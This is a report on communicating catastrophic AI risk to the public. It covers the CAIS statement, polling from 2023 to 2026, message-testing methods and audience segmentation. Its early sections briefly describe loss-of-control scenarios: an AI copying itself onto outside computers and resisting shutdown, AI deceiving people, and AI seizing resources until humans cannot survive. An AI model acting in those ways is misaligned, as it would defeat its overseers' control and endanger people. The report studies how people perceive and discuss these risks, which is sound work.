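# Communicating catastrophic AI risk to lay audiences: explainers, prize competitions and evidence on how people respond

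## What the communicator is trying to do, and how success is measured

Communicating catastrophic AI risk to a lay audience means explaining to people with no professional knowledge of AI why some researchers and executives think advanced AI could cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control. People have tried to do this with articles, videos, talks, films, books and single sentences, and some have paid prizes for better attempts. Researchers have begun to measure how audiences respond, but their results are hard to compare, mostly because messages can have different effects, such as worrying people, seeming convincing or getting people to sign something.

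AI could lead to catastrophe in two ways. One is misuse, where people use an AI system to cause destruction. When reporters asked Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, for examples in 2023, his list included bioweapons made with the help of AI (Bova, 2023, *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*). The other is loss of control, which Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, describe as the worry that more advanced systems could elude human control. An example would be a system that copies itself onto computers its developers do not run and keeps working after they try to switch it off.

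Extinction is the worst outcome of either route. For example, a system far more capable than people might take over land and energy for its own projects until humans could no longer survive. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that would end humanity or permanently disempower it. An engineered disease that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it. Present harms are the ones people already see or expect soon, such as job loss, harm to children, bias and misinformation.

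### From specialist debate to public campaign

In August 2022 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, complained that newcomers might have to read books or very long series of online posts to learn why anyone worried about extinction from AI. It offered prizes for explainers and released the best entries from an earlier contest for short arguments. An explainer here means a work in any medium that sets out a risk and the reasons for it to people who do not know the field. CAIS was concerned first with professional opinion, as it thought very few of the technologists, researchers and policymakers working on AI took the danger seriously. It hoped more public discussion would shift the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can voice without being dismissed.

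The campaign reached front pages on 30 May 2023 with the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

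The statement is not an explainer by the definition above, because it contains no account of how extinction would happen, no probability and no policy. CAIS wanted to make the worry easier to voice and to create common knowledge of which experts shared it. A forum post announcing the statement, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, again lists shifting the Overton window among its aims. Hendrycks gave the Australian broadcaster ABC a simpler reason, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", according to Vincent in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*.

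Pollsters later asked the public whether they agreed with the CAIS statement, which was written as a political text and is an awkward way to measure opinion. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* raises the possibility that comparing AI with other threats provokes a backlash, either because people rate those threats highly or because they find the comparison hard to believe. Someone who rejects the statement for that reason may still want action on AI.

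Two longer works followed in 2025: *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. In November 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues judged in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that three years of prominent warnings had produced no mass mobilisation, and that *AI 2027* had won media attention only briefly.

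More warnings then came from inside the laboratories. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and NDTV reported that a researcher had left the company, warning that AI could kill all humans.

### Six outcomes that can move separately

A communicator may want any of six results. Most of the examples in the table below come from three studies. The first is the survey work by Trippenbach and colleagues. The second, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about the 2025 book. The third, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), studied political messages about AI and jobs.

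| Outcome | What it is | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Knowing what the danger is and how it would come about | A question with a right answer; Battiston and colleagues asked how language models work |
| Stated probability | The chance a person gives to a catastrophe | Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95% |
| Concern | Whether people worry when someone asks them about the issue | A scale from "not at all" to "very" concerned |
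| Salience | How high the issue ranks among the problems people say matter | Trippenbach and colleagues compared AI with war, climate change and unemployment |
| Policy support | Whether people want governments to act, and how | Battiston and colleagues asked whether politicians should intervene |
| Action | What people go on to do | Signatures on a real petition |

Concern and salience are the measures that diverge most often. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of people say that loss of control worries them, yet in their own survey of five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A politician who reads only the 60% figure will expect more pressure from voters than the ranking supports.

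Policy support and action can even move in opposite directions. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They gave some respondents an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced version of a fictitious political statement about automation and AI, and gave the rest no statement. The balanced version raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 4.0 percentage points, but the optimistic and balanced versions lowered people's willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points.

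The gap between what people said and what they did was even larger. Almost 43% of respondents said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but only about 3% of the sample did. Those who signed also seem to have had different preferences. In the survey, people who had read no statement chose the pessimistic petition about as often as the balanced one (17% against 16%). Of the actual signatures, which came from the whole sample, 52% were for the balanced petition and 36% for the pessimistic one. These results are about jobs, and their sizes may be quite different for extinction. Still, the gap between intention and signature is a good reason to distrust any study that only asks people whether they would sign.

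A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade people to act by describing a serious threat to them. Efficacy is a person's belief that some action would reduce the threat and that they can take it. Someone who fully believes a warning may still do nothing because they can't think of a useful step.

### The study designs

A poll records what a sample of people think at one moment. It can show how common a view is if the sample resembles the population, but not what caused the view or how a message would affect it.

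Researchers measure the effect of messages with randomised survey experiments, which assign people by chance to different messages, or to none, and compare their answers. Because chance alone decides who reads what, a difference between the groups larger than luck would explain must come from the messages. Hoes and Gilardi ran three such experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The existential-risk headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, but had no consistent effect on their views of present harms.

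Results from this design still depend on how the questions are worded. The first study asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm, so someone who thought AI could cause a harm but never would might still rate it as likely. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem and added separate questions on likelihood and impact. They had also registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they corrected for the number of tests because a few of that many will appear to succeed by chance. After the correction, the rise in the third study was still statistically significant on the five-point scale but not on a ten-point version of the same measure. The effect is probably real, but its size is too uncertain to give as a single figure.

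A pre-post study asks the same people questions before and after a message, often with no comparison group. It can show that answers changed, but not why. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard, then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and from the audience. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed both surveys. Their average stated probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of them (61%) did not change their answer.

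In the same audience, agreement with the CAIS sentence had little room to rise, because 93% already agreed before Soares spoke. Afterwards 96% did. The share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73% to 85%. A communicator who had asked only whether people agreed would have concluded that the evening had almost no effect.

Some of the rise in stated probability may be a demand effect, in which respondents change their answers because they guess what the researcher or speaker wants. These respondents answered the same questions again just after hearing an hour of argument about extinction. Kestin and Soares concede that anonymous answers reduce this pressure but don't remove it. One of the two researchers was also the speaker, promoting his own book, which adds to this pressure. Randomly assigning a second group to a talk on another topic would have shown how much answers change without the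 argument.

MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling) ranks messages by asking people to pick the most and least compelling from each of several small sets. Trippenbach and colleagues gave 1,063 Americans fifteen such choices, each among four messages drawn from a pool of eighteen. Forcing a choice avoids a problem with rating scales, on which people tend to give everything a high mark. However, the resulting ranking doesn't show how many of the messages, if any, changed people's minds.

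In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial to record their reactions second by second as they listen to a speaker. The results can show which phrases made the group like the speaker more or less. The groups are usually small, and the reactions may not last until the next day.

### Finding a message convincing and being convinced

MaxDiff and most rating questions measure perceived persuasiveness, which is how convincing people say a message is. Actual persuasiveness is how much the message changes beliefs or behaviour compared with no message or a control message. Perceived persuasiveness is far cheaper to measure because one short survey can cover dozens of drafts, so it is important to know whether it predicts actual persuasiveness.

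Studies often find that the people who rate a message highly are also the people whose views change most after it. This correlation compares people, so it doesn't show which of two messages works better. Suppose three people read message A, rate it 6, 7 and 8 out of ten, and raise their stated probability of a catastrophe by 2, 3 and 4 percentage points. Three others read message B, rate it 5, 6 and 7, and raise theirs by 3, 4 and 5 points. In each group the higher raters moved more, and across all six people the correlation between rating and change is about 0.45. But A has the higher average rating (7 against 6) and B has the larger average effect (4 points against 3), so a communicator who chose by ratings would choose the less effective message.

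Whether this happens often in practice is disputed. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, a study of political advertising, relied on ratings and cited newer randomised work to justify this. In that work, anti-vaping advertisements that people initially rated as more persuasive left participants less susceptible to vaping much later. This is weak support for ranking AI messages by their ratings, because vaping is a familiar risk that people can avoid by quitting, whereas extinction from AI is unfamiliar and a reader cannot avoid it that way.

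Measured success also depends on what a message is compared with. The difference between two messages can be tiny even when both work well compared with no message. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* reports that differences between versions of a message tend to be small and highly variable, and adds that this leaves open whether persuasive messages work at all.

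### Explaining and campaigning

All six outcomes except understanding can improve while the audience learns nothing. The main difference between explaining and campaigning is that a campaign succeeds when more people worry, agree or act, while an explanation succeeds when readers can judge the risk better, which may well leave them less worried than before. At the Harvard event, two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. Ten people are too few to support a conclusion, but an explainer need not count such a fall as a failure.

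The Harvard survey did not test what people had learned. It asked how confident they were in their estimates, and confidence rose, most of all among those who had known little about the subject. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign of greater clarity. It might be, but newcomers can also feel surer after an hour's discussion, even one that includes counterarguments, without being better able to judge.

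An explainer can give readers a rule for judging risks themselves. Price (2024) offers one in the title of *Big bang, low bar*: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Readers can try the rule on aircraft or space shuttles first, and can accept it while still disputing how likely an AI disaster is. Price also uses the rule for some advocacy, against a 2023 *Nature* editorial that had called talk of existential risk fearmongering. He answers the objection that the rule would forbid almost anything if the imagined disaster were large enough. He replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny, so readers still have to judge the evidence for those probabilities.

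Trippenbach and colleagues say that their aim is mobilisation. They recommend vivid stories of harm that has already happened, such as suicides after conversations with chatbots, because people judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. They write that such stories are relevant to raising salience "regardless of how common they may be", but acknowledge that judging frequency this way leads people to think these cases are more common than they may be. A campaign could therefore use only true stories and successfully mobilise readers, yet leave them with a less accurate estimate of the danger than they had before.

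## Finding out what the audience already believes

An explainer can easily spend half its length proving something its readers already accept. Communicators can avoid this by asking people from the intended audience a few questions before writing. The answers also provide a baseline for measuring later whether the explainer changed anything.

National polls are a free substitute, but a particular audience can be very different from the country. In a 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, 59% of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement, whereas nearly everyone at the Harvard talk already agreed with it. Most of that audience didn't need to hear an argument that the risk deserves attention, though many other Americans would have.

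The communicator should first ask people to name the most important problems facing the country, without mentioning AI, because people who have just answered questions about AI are more likely to name it. Questions about worry, the likelihood of a catastrophe and people's reasons can follow. The communicator should ask about worry separately for people's own lives and for society. Clearer Thinking, a research and education site, asked both questions on a scale from 0 to 5. Concern about society averaged about half a point higher, and only 2.4% of participants were more concerned about themselves.

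Testing what people know is also useful, since two equally worried people may have very different ideas of what AI can do. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under half of American adults could accurately judge AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer could accurately judge its ability to act to prevent its own shutdown. An explainer about loss of control that assumes people already understand these abilities will probably lose much of a typical audience.

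### The polls of autumn 2026

Several pollsters asked Americans about AI and human survival in September and October 2026, while warnings from people in the industry were in the news. Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% answered "almost certain" when asked about the risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. Another 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

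Trump and Harris voters differed less on the danger than on what to do about it. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of each group chose "almost certain", but 58% of Harris voters wanted to pause AI development, compared with 44% of Trump voters. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it, while 26% thought those leaders were marketing their products.

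CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. They wanted companies to slow development but not stop it.

On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The fieldwork details come from Al-Ahed News, a partisan outlet repeating agency copy. Its *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* reports that the poll surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September and had a margin of error of 3.5 points.

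Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. More people chose humans using AI (52%) than autonomous agents (33%). A writer who means loss of control but warns only that "AI could threaten humanity" may therefore leave many readers thinking about misuse.

In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% of respondents saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), many jobs disappearing (65%) and people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62%).

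### Why the totals differ

Earlier polls widen the spread further. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 US adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Eight months later, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll by the online magazine The Argument in which only 27% of registered voters thought extinction by AI likely. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reported in summer 2025 that 69% of adults had that concern.

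| Fieldwork | Pollster | US sample | Subject of the question | Answers counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July–4 Aug 2025 | Verasight | 1,509 adults | AI dominating humans | Somewhat, very or extremely concerned | 69% |
| 23–27 Oct 2025 | YouGov for Yahoo News | 1,770 adults | AI destroying humanity | Somewhat or very likely | 53% |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | The Argument | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity going extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |
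| 13–15 Sept 2026 | Public First for Politico | 2,064 adults | Advanced AI destroying humanity | Moderate risk, significant risk or almost certain | 63% |
| 24–27 Sept 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 adults | Future AI systems threatening human survival | Somewhat or very concerned | 73% |
| October 2026 | ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | More than 2,500 people | Human extinction due to the growth of AI | High risk | 33% |

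The questions in the four polls on likelihood and risk most likely measured different things. If the polls formed a series, belief in the danger would have halved between October 2025 and June 2026, more than doubled by September, and almost halved again in October.

A woman who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity can truthfully say that she is very concerned and that the risk is moderate, but she should say that extinction is unlikely. She would therefore count towards the totals of Quinnipiac and Public First, but not those of YouGov or The Argument. Asking whether people are "concerned" usually gives the highest totals because people can be concerned about an outcome they don't expect. "High risk" is harder to interpret, as some people will use it for a likely event and others for a very bad one.

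Pollsters also choose which answers to add together. Verasight asked "How concerned are you about the following issues surrounding AI?", and its 69% total falls to 41% without the 28% who were only somewhat concerned. Leaving out "moderate" cuts Public First's total from 63% to 37%. The 33% who saw a "high risk" in October may also combine two answers, since iDNES.cz's Czech report on the same poll, *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, describes similar totals in it as "high or very high" risk.

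The surrounding questions also affect answers. People may rate extinction lower when it is listed with hacking and job losses than when they are asked about it alone. Some respondents also seem to agree with whatever sounds plausible. In the YouGov poll, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and Android Central reports that 61% thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence". At least 24% of the sample must have called both likely. Both could come true, but few people who had thought about the subject for long would expect them to, so many of these answers are probably not firm opinions.

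### Whether belief in the danger has risen

YouGov's 53% and Public First's 63%, from polls a year apart, can't show whether fear of extinction rose or fell, because the polls offered different answer options. Treating Public First's "moderate risk" as equivalent to YouGov's "somewhat likely" gives a rise of ten points. Leaving out the moderate answers lowers Public First's figure to 37%, which gives a fall of sixteen points.

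Questions that pollsters repeat in the same words are much better evidence. Quinnipiac has asked several times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share answering "more harm" rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55%. In September 2026 it was 53%, a change well within sampling error. So pessimism about everyday effects rose before the autumn's warnings about extinction and then stayed about level. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults.

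People grew more pessimistic about AI without feeling better informed about it. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), which tracks answers to repeated questions, found that 47% of respondents said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI in April 2025, and 45% said so in March 2026.

Pulse, a large tracking survey by Rethink Priorities, covers the years before. Researchers asked US adults how much they worried about AI's effects on their lives and on society, and compared the answers with those from two earlier surveys. A randomly chosen respondent from early 2025 would be more worried than one from April 2023 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The same comparison between early 2025 and summer 2024 gives 51%. Worry therefore rose modestly over the whole period, but hardly at all after summer 2024.

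Together these results make it fairly certain that general unease about AI has risen since 2023. Whether more people now expect extinction is still unclear, because the polls on that subject used different questions. Quinnipiac could measure any future change by repeating its question about human survival in the same words.

### Worry and priority

Most of the roughly 5,600 respondents to the 2025 Pulse survey worried about AI "only a little bit" (37%) or "not at all" (19%). Another 29% worried "a fair amount", which leaves about 15% who worried more than that. Verasight found 69% concerned a few months later, but it named a frightening outcome and asked for a reaction, while the Pulse question was about worry in general. Someone who finds AI domination alarming when a pollster mentions it may rarely think about it otherwise.

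Pulse also showed that worry about severe dangers does not replace worry about present harms. Specialists often argue about which of the two deserves attention, but most of the public seem willing to worry about both. About half the sample rated their agreement with statements about AI from −3 to +3. A statement about bias and privacy averaged 1.4, a statement that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2, and people who agreed with one tended to agree with the other. A version of the bias and privacy statement that also dismissed speculative dangers averaged only 1.0.

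None of this measures salience. The low ranking of AI that Trippenbach and colleagues reported comes from a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, ran the survey. The researchers suggest that people see AI as one of several pressures that make life less secure. If so, a ranking could understate its importance, because a person afraid of losing a job to AI may choose "unemployment" from the list, and that answer won't be counted under AI.

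The Argument's June 2026 poll is more useful on extinction, because the same people answered both questions. Jain reports that 27% of voters thought extinction by AI was likely, 6% put AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two. That means about 2% of voters did both, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else who put AI in their top two. These small percentages are sensitive to rounding, but they suggest that believing in the danger made people hardly more likely to treat it as a priority. An explainer that only convinces readers that extinction is likely may therefore do little to make AI a priority for them.

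Salience may have risen since June. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI entered the top ten for the first time in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears. Fear of AI harming the political process came third, and fear of AI hurting the economy came seventh. But Chapman collected the answers in the spring, before the autumn's warnings. A ranking of fears also differs from a ranking of political issues, because people may be very afraid of a world war and still vote on the price of food.

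iDNES.cz reports that by October, AI had also become prominent in the midterm campaign, including close races for governor of Ohio and for Senate seats in Ohio and Michigan. Much of the debate was about data centers, which about two-thirds of Americans did not want companies to build. Voters can oppose a data center near their home without having any view on whether AI could cause human extinction.

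The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Because respondents could call everything important, the result is evidence of concern and policy support, but not of how highly people rank AI among other issues. AI has probably become a bigger political issue during 2026, but someone would have to repeat the ranking questions from Seismic or The Argument to show how much bigger, and whether fear of catastrophe is part of the reason.

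### Why people reject the CAIS statement

Writers learn more from why people disagree than from how many do. In the 2023 survey, 26% of Americans disagreed with the CAIS statement. Rethink Priorities then recruited a new sample of 1,101 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked them to explain their answers. The researchers sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed by the reasons they gave, and one comment could contain several.

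| Reason | Share of objectors | What the objectors meant |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36.0% | Climate change, war, pandemics or other problems matter more |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | AI will not wipe people out, though it may do other harm |
| Not yet | 21.6% | Today's AI is too weak, or the danger is far off |
| Control | 8.8% | People program AI, regulate it or can switch it off |
| Benefits | 8.8% | AI will do good, or people should welcome it |
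| Not capable | 5.0% | AI lacks the intelligence, feelings or independence to do harm |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | The fear comes from films |
| Not physical | 0.6% | AI has no body |

The most common reason for objecting to the statement was that other problems should take priority. People who gave this reason may accept every step of an argument about loss of control and still think that climate change should come first. The statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war probably made this objection more common, but many people brought up climate change unprompted. Objectors younger than the median age were more likely to mention other priorities (43% against 28%). The researchers had not planned to compare age groups, so this result needs confirming in a larger sample.

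Many people who answered "not yet" did not explain why a danger some years away needs no preparation now. Rethink Priorities suggests that communicators could make the case for preparing early, which doesn't require claiming that the danger is close. These comments date from 2023, when one respondent pointed out that Siri could not take dictation reliably. After three more years of progress, and a summer of news about rogue AI agents, fewer people may answer "not yet". A communicator should collect fresh comments before building an explainer around the old percentages.

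About 30 respondents (8.8%) wrote that people would stay in control, and only two (0.6%) mentioned AI's lack of a body, so the figures for these less common reasons rest on very few people. But a rare objection can still point to a common gap in knowledge. The Future of Life Institute's results suggest that more than half of adults misjudge whether AI can resist a shutdown, and many people may hold a belief like this without thinking to offer it as a reason.

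The sample was not representative, and the researchers did not weight it to match the population. They also warn that people may not know the real causes of their opinions and may invent reasons when asked. A man who dislikes alarming messages in general might give the more reasonable-sounding objection that nuclear war is more urgent, and answering it would not change his mind. The categories are a good list of points to address, but they don't show which answers would persuade anyone.

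### Sorting an audience into segments

Campaigns often divide the public into segments, groups of people with similar attitudes, so they can write for the most promising ones. Seismic did this with its five-country survey, in which respondents placed themselves on fifteen sliders, each between two opposed statements. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the two steps used to turn the answers into segments.

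The researchers first used principal component analysis to combine questions whose answers tend to go together into a smaller number of scores. Without this step, five similar questions about civic action would count five times as much as a single question about jobs. They gave each country equal weight, so Polish opinion shaped the scores as much as American opinion did.

The second step was a Gaussian mixture model. It treats the population as a set of overlapping clouds of people, each densest at its centre, and estimates the position, shape and size of each cloud. The model gives every respondent a probability of belonging to each cloud, and the researchers assigned each person to the most probable one. To choose the number of clouds they used the Bayesian Information Criterion:

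BIC = −2 log L + k log n

L measures how well the model fits the answers, k is the number of quantities it estimates and n is the number of respondents. A lower value is better. More clouds always allow a closer fit, but they also raise k, so the formula penalises clouds that barely improve the fit. The researchers chose twenty segments on this basis.

They picked out five of the twenty groups because their members are ready to take civic action and either worry about AI or have jobs exposed to it. They recommend two in particular. Tech-Positive Urbanites, an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, are well educated, use AI heavily and protest more often than average. They worry mainly about their own jobs. World Guardians, an estimated 31.2 million, are somewhat older, more affluent and socially progressive. They feel fairly safe in their own jobs but worry about AI's effects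 on society, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation.

Seismic's results suggest that the Urbanites use AI heavily, are very worried about it and are politically active. A communicator who looked only at the overall trend in Chapman's survey, where people who used AI a lot worried about it less, might ignore heavy users and miss this segment.

However, Seismic chose these segments because they were already concerned and active, and did not measure how they responded to a message. People who are already active may not be easy to persuade. Suppose reading a message raises the share of people who would sign a petition from 60% to 62% in one segment and from 20% to 30% in another. The first segment still supplies more signatures per thousand people, but the message adds five times as many in the second. Seismic's later MaxDiff test does not show how these segments respond to messages,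 because it used a separate American sample and reported its results by demographic group.

The segments may also be less distinct than their names imply. A mixture model will divide people into clusters even if opinion varies smoothly across the population, and it may use several clusters to describe one irregularly shaped group. Someone with a 40% probability of being a World Guardian and a 35% probability of belonging to another segment appears in the results as a World Guardian. To find out whether the segments are useful for persuasion, researchers would have to run a randomised survey experiment within each one and compare how much opinions changed.

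## Choosing which danger to talk about

Communicators who know what an audience believes also have to choose which danger to talk about. They can talk about extinction directly, talk only about present harms, or begin with a present harm and connect it to a catastrophe. People who agree about the size of the risk still disagree about this choice, partly because they want different outcomes.

### The case for each approach

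The most direct argument for talking about extinction is that much of the public has never heard the reasons to expect it. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, sees a "massive awareness gap with the public", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. ControlAI has turned to popular video creators to close it, and an episode it sponsored of the science series SciShow drew 1.8 million views. Communicators who mention only jobs will leave that gap open and may also win support for the wrong policies. A voter worried about unemployment may want retraining or wage insurance, neither of which would stop an AI system from escaping its developers' control.

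Some people prefer to talk about present harms because they think these matter more. Hoes and Gilardi cite Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two critics of the AI industry who argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 for focusing on real harm over "end-of-humanity hype". Such critics often add that talk of extinction helps technology companies by drawing attention away from what their products already do.

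Trippenbach and colleagues also recommend talking about present harms, but they take extinction seriously and want rules that would prevent it. They doubt that warnings about extinction will produce those rules. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and so find scenarios like *AI 2027* unrealistic, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They draw all three ideas from research on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI.

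Their other evidence comes from Google searches between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, peaking when the CAIS statement came out. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose together with searches for "AI suicide" after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. The timing suggests that one family's story raised public interest in regulation more than years of warnings had. However, searches closely follow news coverage, and few people who want a law will look it up.

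The third approach is to link the two dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues want to link them mainly through policy. Anger about chatbots and suicide might lead lawmakers to require independent audits and safety tests before release, impose legal liability and protect whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. The researchers compare this with environmentalism, where campaigns on air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into one agenda. They admit that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots, or that the industry might persuade people that the campaign is a moral panic.

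A communicator can also link present concerns to catastrophic ones within a single message. The script for Engagious' dial test, *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), starts with present concerns and then moves to catastrophic ones.

Campaigners who link extinction risk to more familiar harms make it easy for opponents to question their sincerity. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* raises the possibility that critics of AI are "just promoting whatever concerns they think will sway the public". Someone who privately fears extinction and talks only about chatbots is open to that charge. The best defence against it is to draw only links that are real. A chatbot that encourages self-harm against its developer's wishes and a system that resists being switched off may both behave that way because developers can't reliably control their models. The link with job loss is weaker, because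 an AI system that replaces accountants could do exactly what its developers intend. An alliance based on jobs might also break up over policy, since a complete halt to AI development could cause a recession.

### The MaxDiff test of six themes

The main evidence for talking about present harms is the MaxDiff test mentioned earlier, which the Seismic Foundation ran with Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They surveyed the 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. They compared the eighteen messages, all of similar length and three on each of six themes, to learn which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

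| Theme | Average result | Differences between wordings and groups |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | Strongest among people aged 65 and over with adult children |
| Children | Second | Most consistent across its three wordings; stronger among women; second choice of people without children |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Did well mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | Low | Strongest among people aged 25 to 34 |
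| Mental health | Low | One wording pulled the average down; people aged 35 to 44 were more receptive |
| Existential risk | Lowest | Worst or second worst in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 |

In their abstract, Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", which is a stronger claim than their result for the youngest adults supports. That result is uncertain, because a sample of this size probably includes little more than a hundred people aged 18 to 24.

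The researchers conclude that concrete, immediate harms score higher than abstract, distant ones. The ranking only partly supports this. Inequality and mental health are both present harms, yet they scored below weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk. The researchers suspect that worries about global security at the time raised the score for weapons. Even so, the test gives more reason to avoid abstract talk of extinction than to avoid talking about catastrophe altogether.

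Differences in general concern don't explain the ranking either. In Seismic's five-country survey, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, similar to the share who worry about loss of control.

### How a MaxDiff score works

The simplest score for a message is:

score = (times people picked it as most compelling − times they picked it as least compelling) / times it appeared

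Each respondent in the Seismic test saw fifteen sets of four messages, and each of the eighteen messages appeared about 3,500 times across the survey. If people picked a message about jobs as the most compelling 1,400 times and as the least compelling 350 times, its score would be (1,400 − 350) / 3,500 = 0.30. A message with those two numbers swapped would score −0.30, and one picked equally often as most and least compelling would score zero.

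In every question, people pick one best message and one worst, so some messages must score below zero however good they all are. If four messages would raise the share of people who sign a petition by 12, 11, 10 and 9 percentage points, people who could judge this perfectly would always pick the 9-point message as the worst. It would score −1, although it works almost as well as the others. The scores would be the same if the effects were 3, 2, 1 and 0 points.

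People can also feel strongly about a message that scores near zero. A message that a quarter of people pick as best and another quarter pick as worst scores the same as one that nobody picks as either. An organisation that needs a few thousand committed volunteers would probably do better with the divisive message.

### How far the ranking can guide a campaign

Trippenbach and colleagues infer from the test that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". The ranking can't establish this, because it measures only perceived persuasiveness. People are poor judges of what they will do, as the gap between promised and actual petition signatures showed.

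The researchers' focus groups give a reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. A message about job loss could therefore win a MaxDiff test because it describes something people recognise, but lead them to retrain rather than sign a petition.

Three wordings are also a small sample for judging a theme. One of the mental health messages read "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average score rises from negative to zero. Three different sentences about extinction might have done better or worse. The researchers accept that they tested few of the possible messages, but still argue that the theme matters more than how a message presents it.

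Some of the organisations involved plan and run campaigns, and the result supports a strategy they recommend. But they also worry about extinction and had no obvious wish for that message to come last. Other researchers could repeat the test cheaply with their own wordings, which would address both the small number of messages and the doubts about independence.

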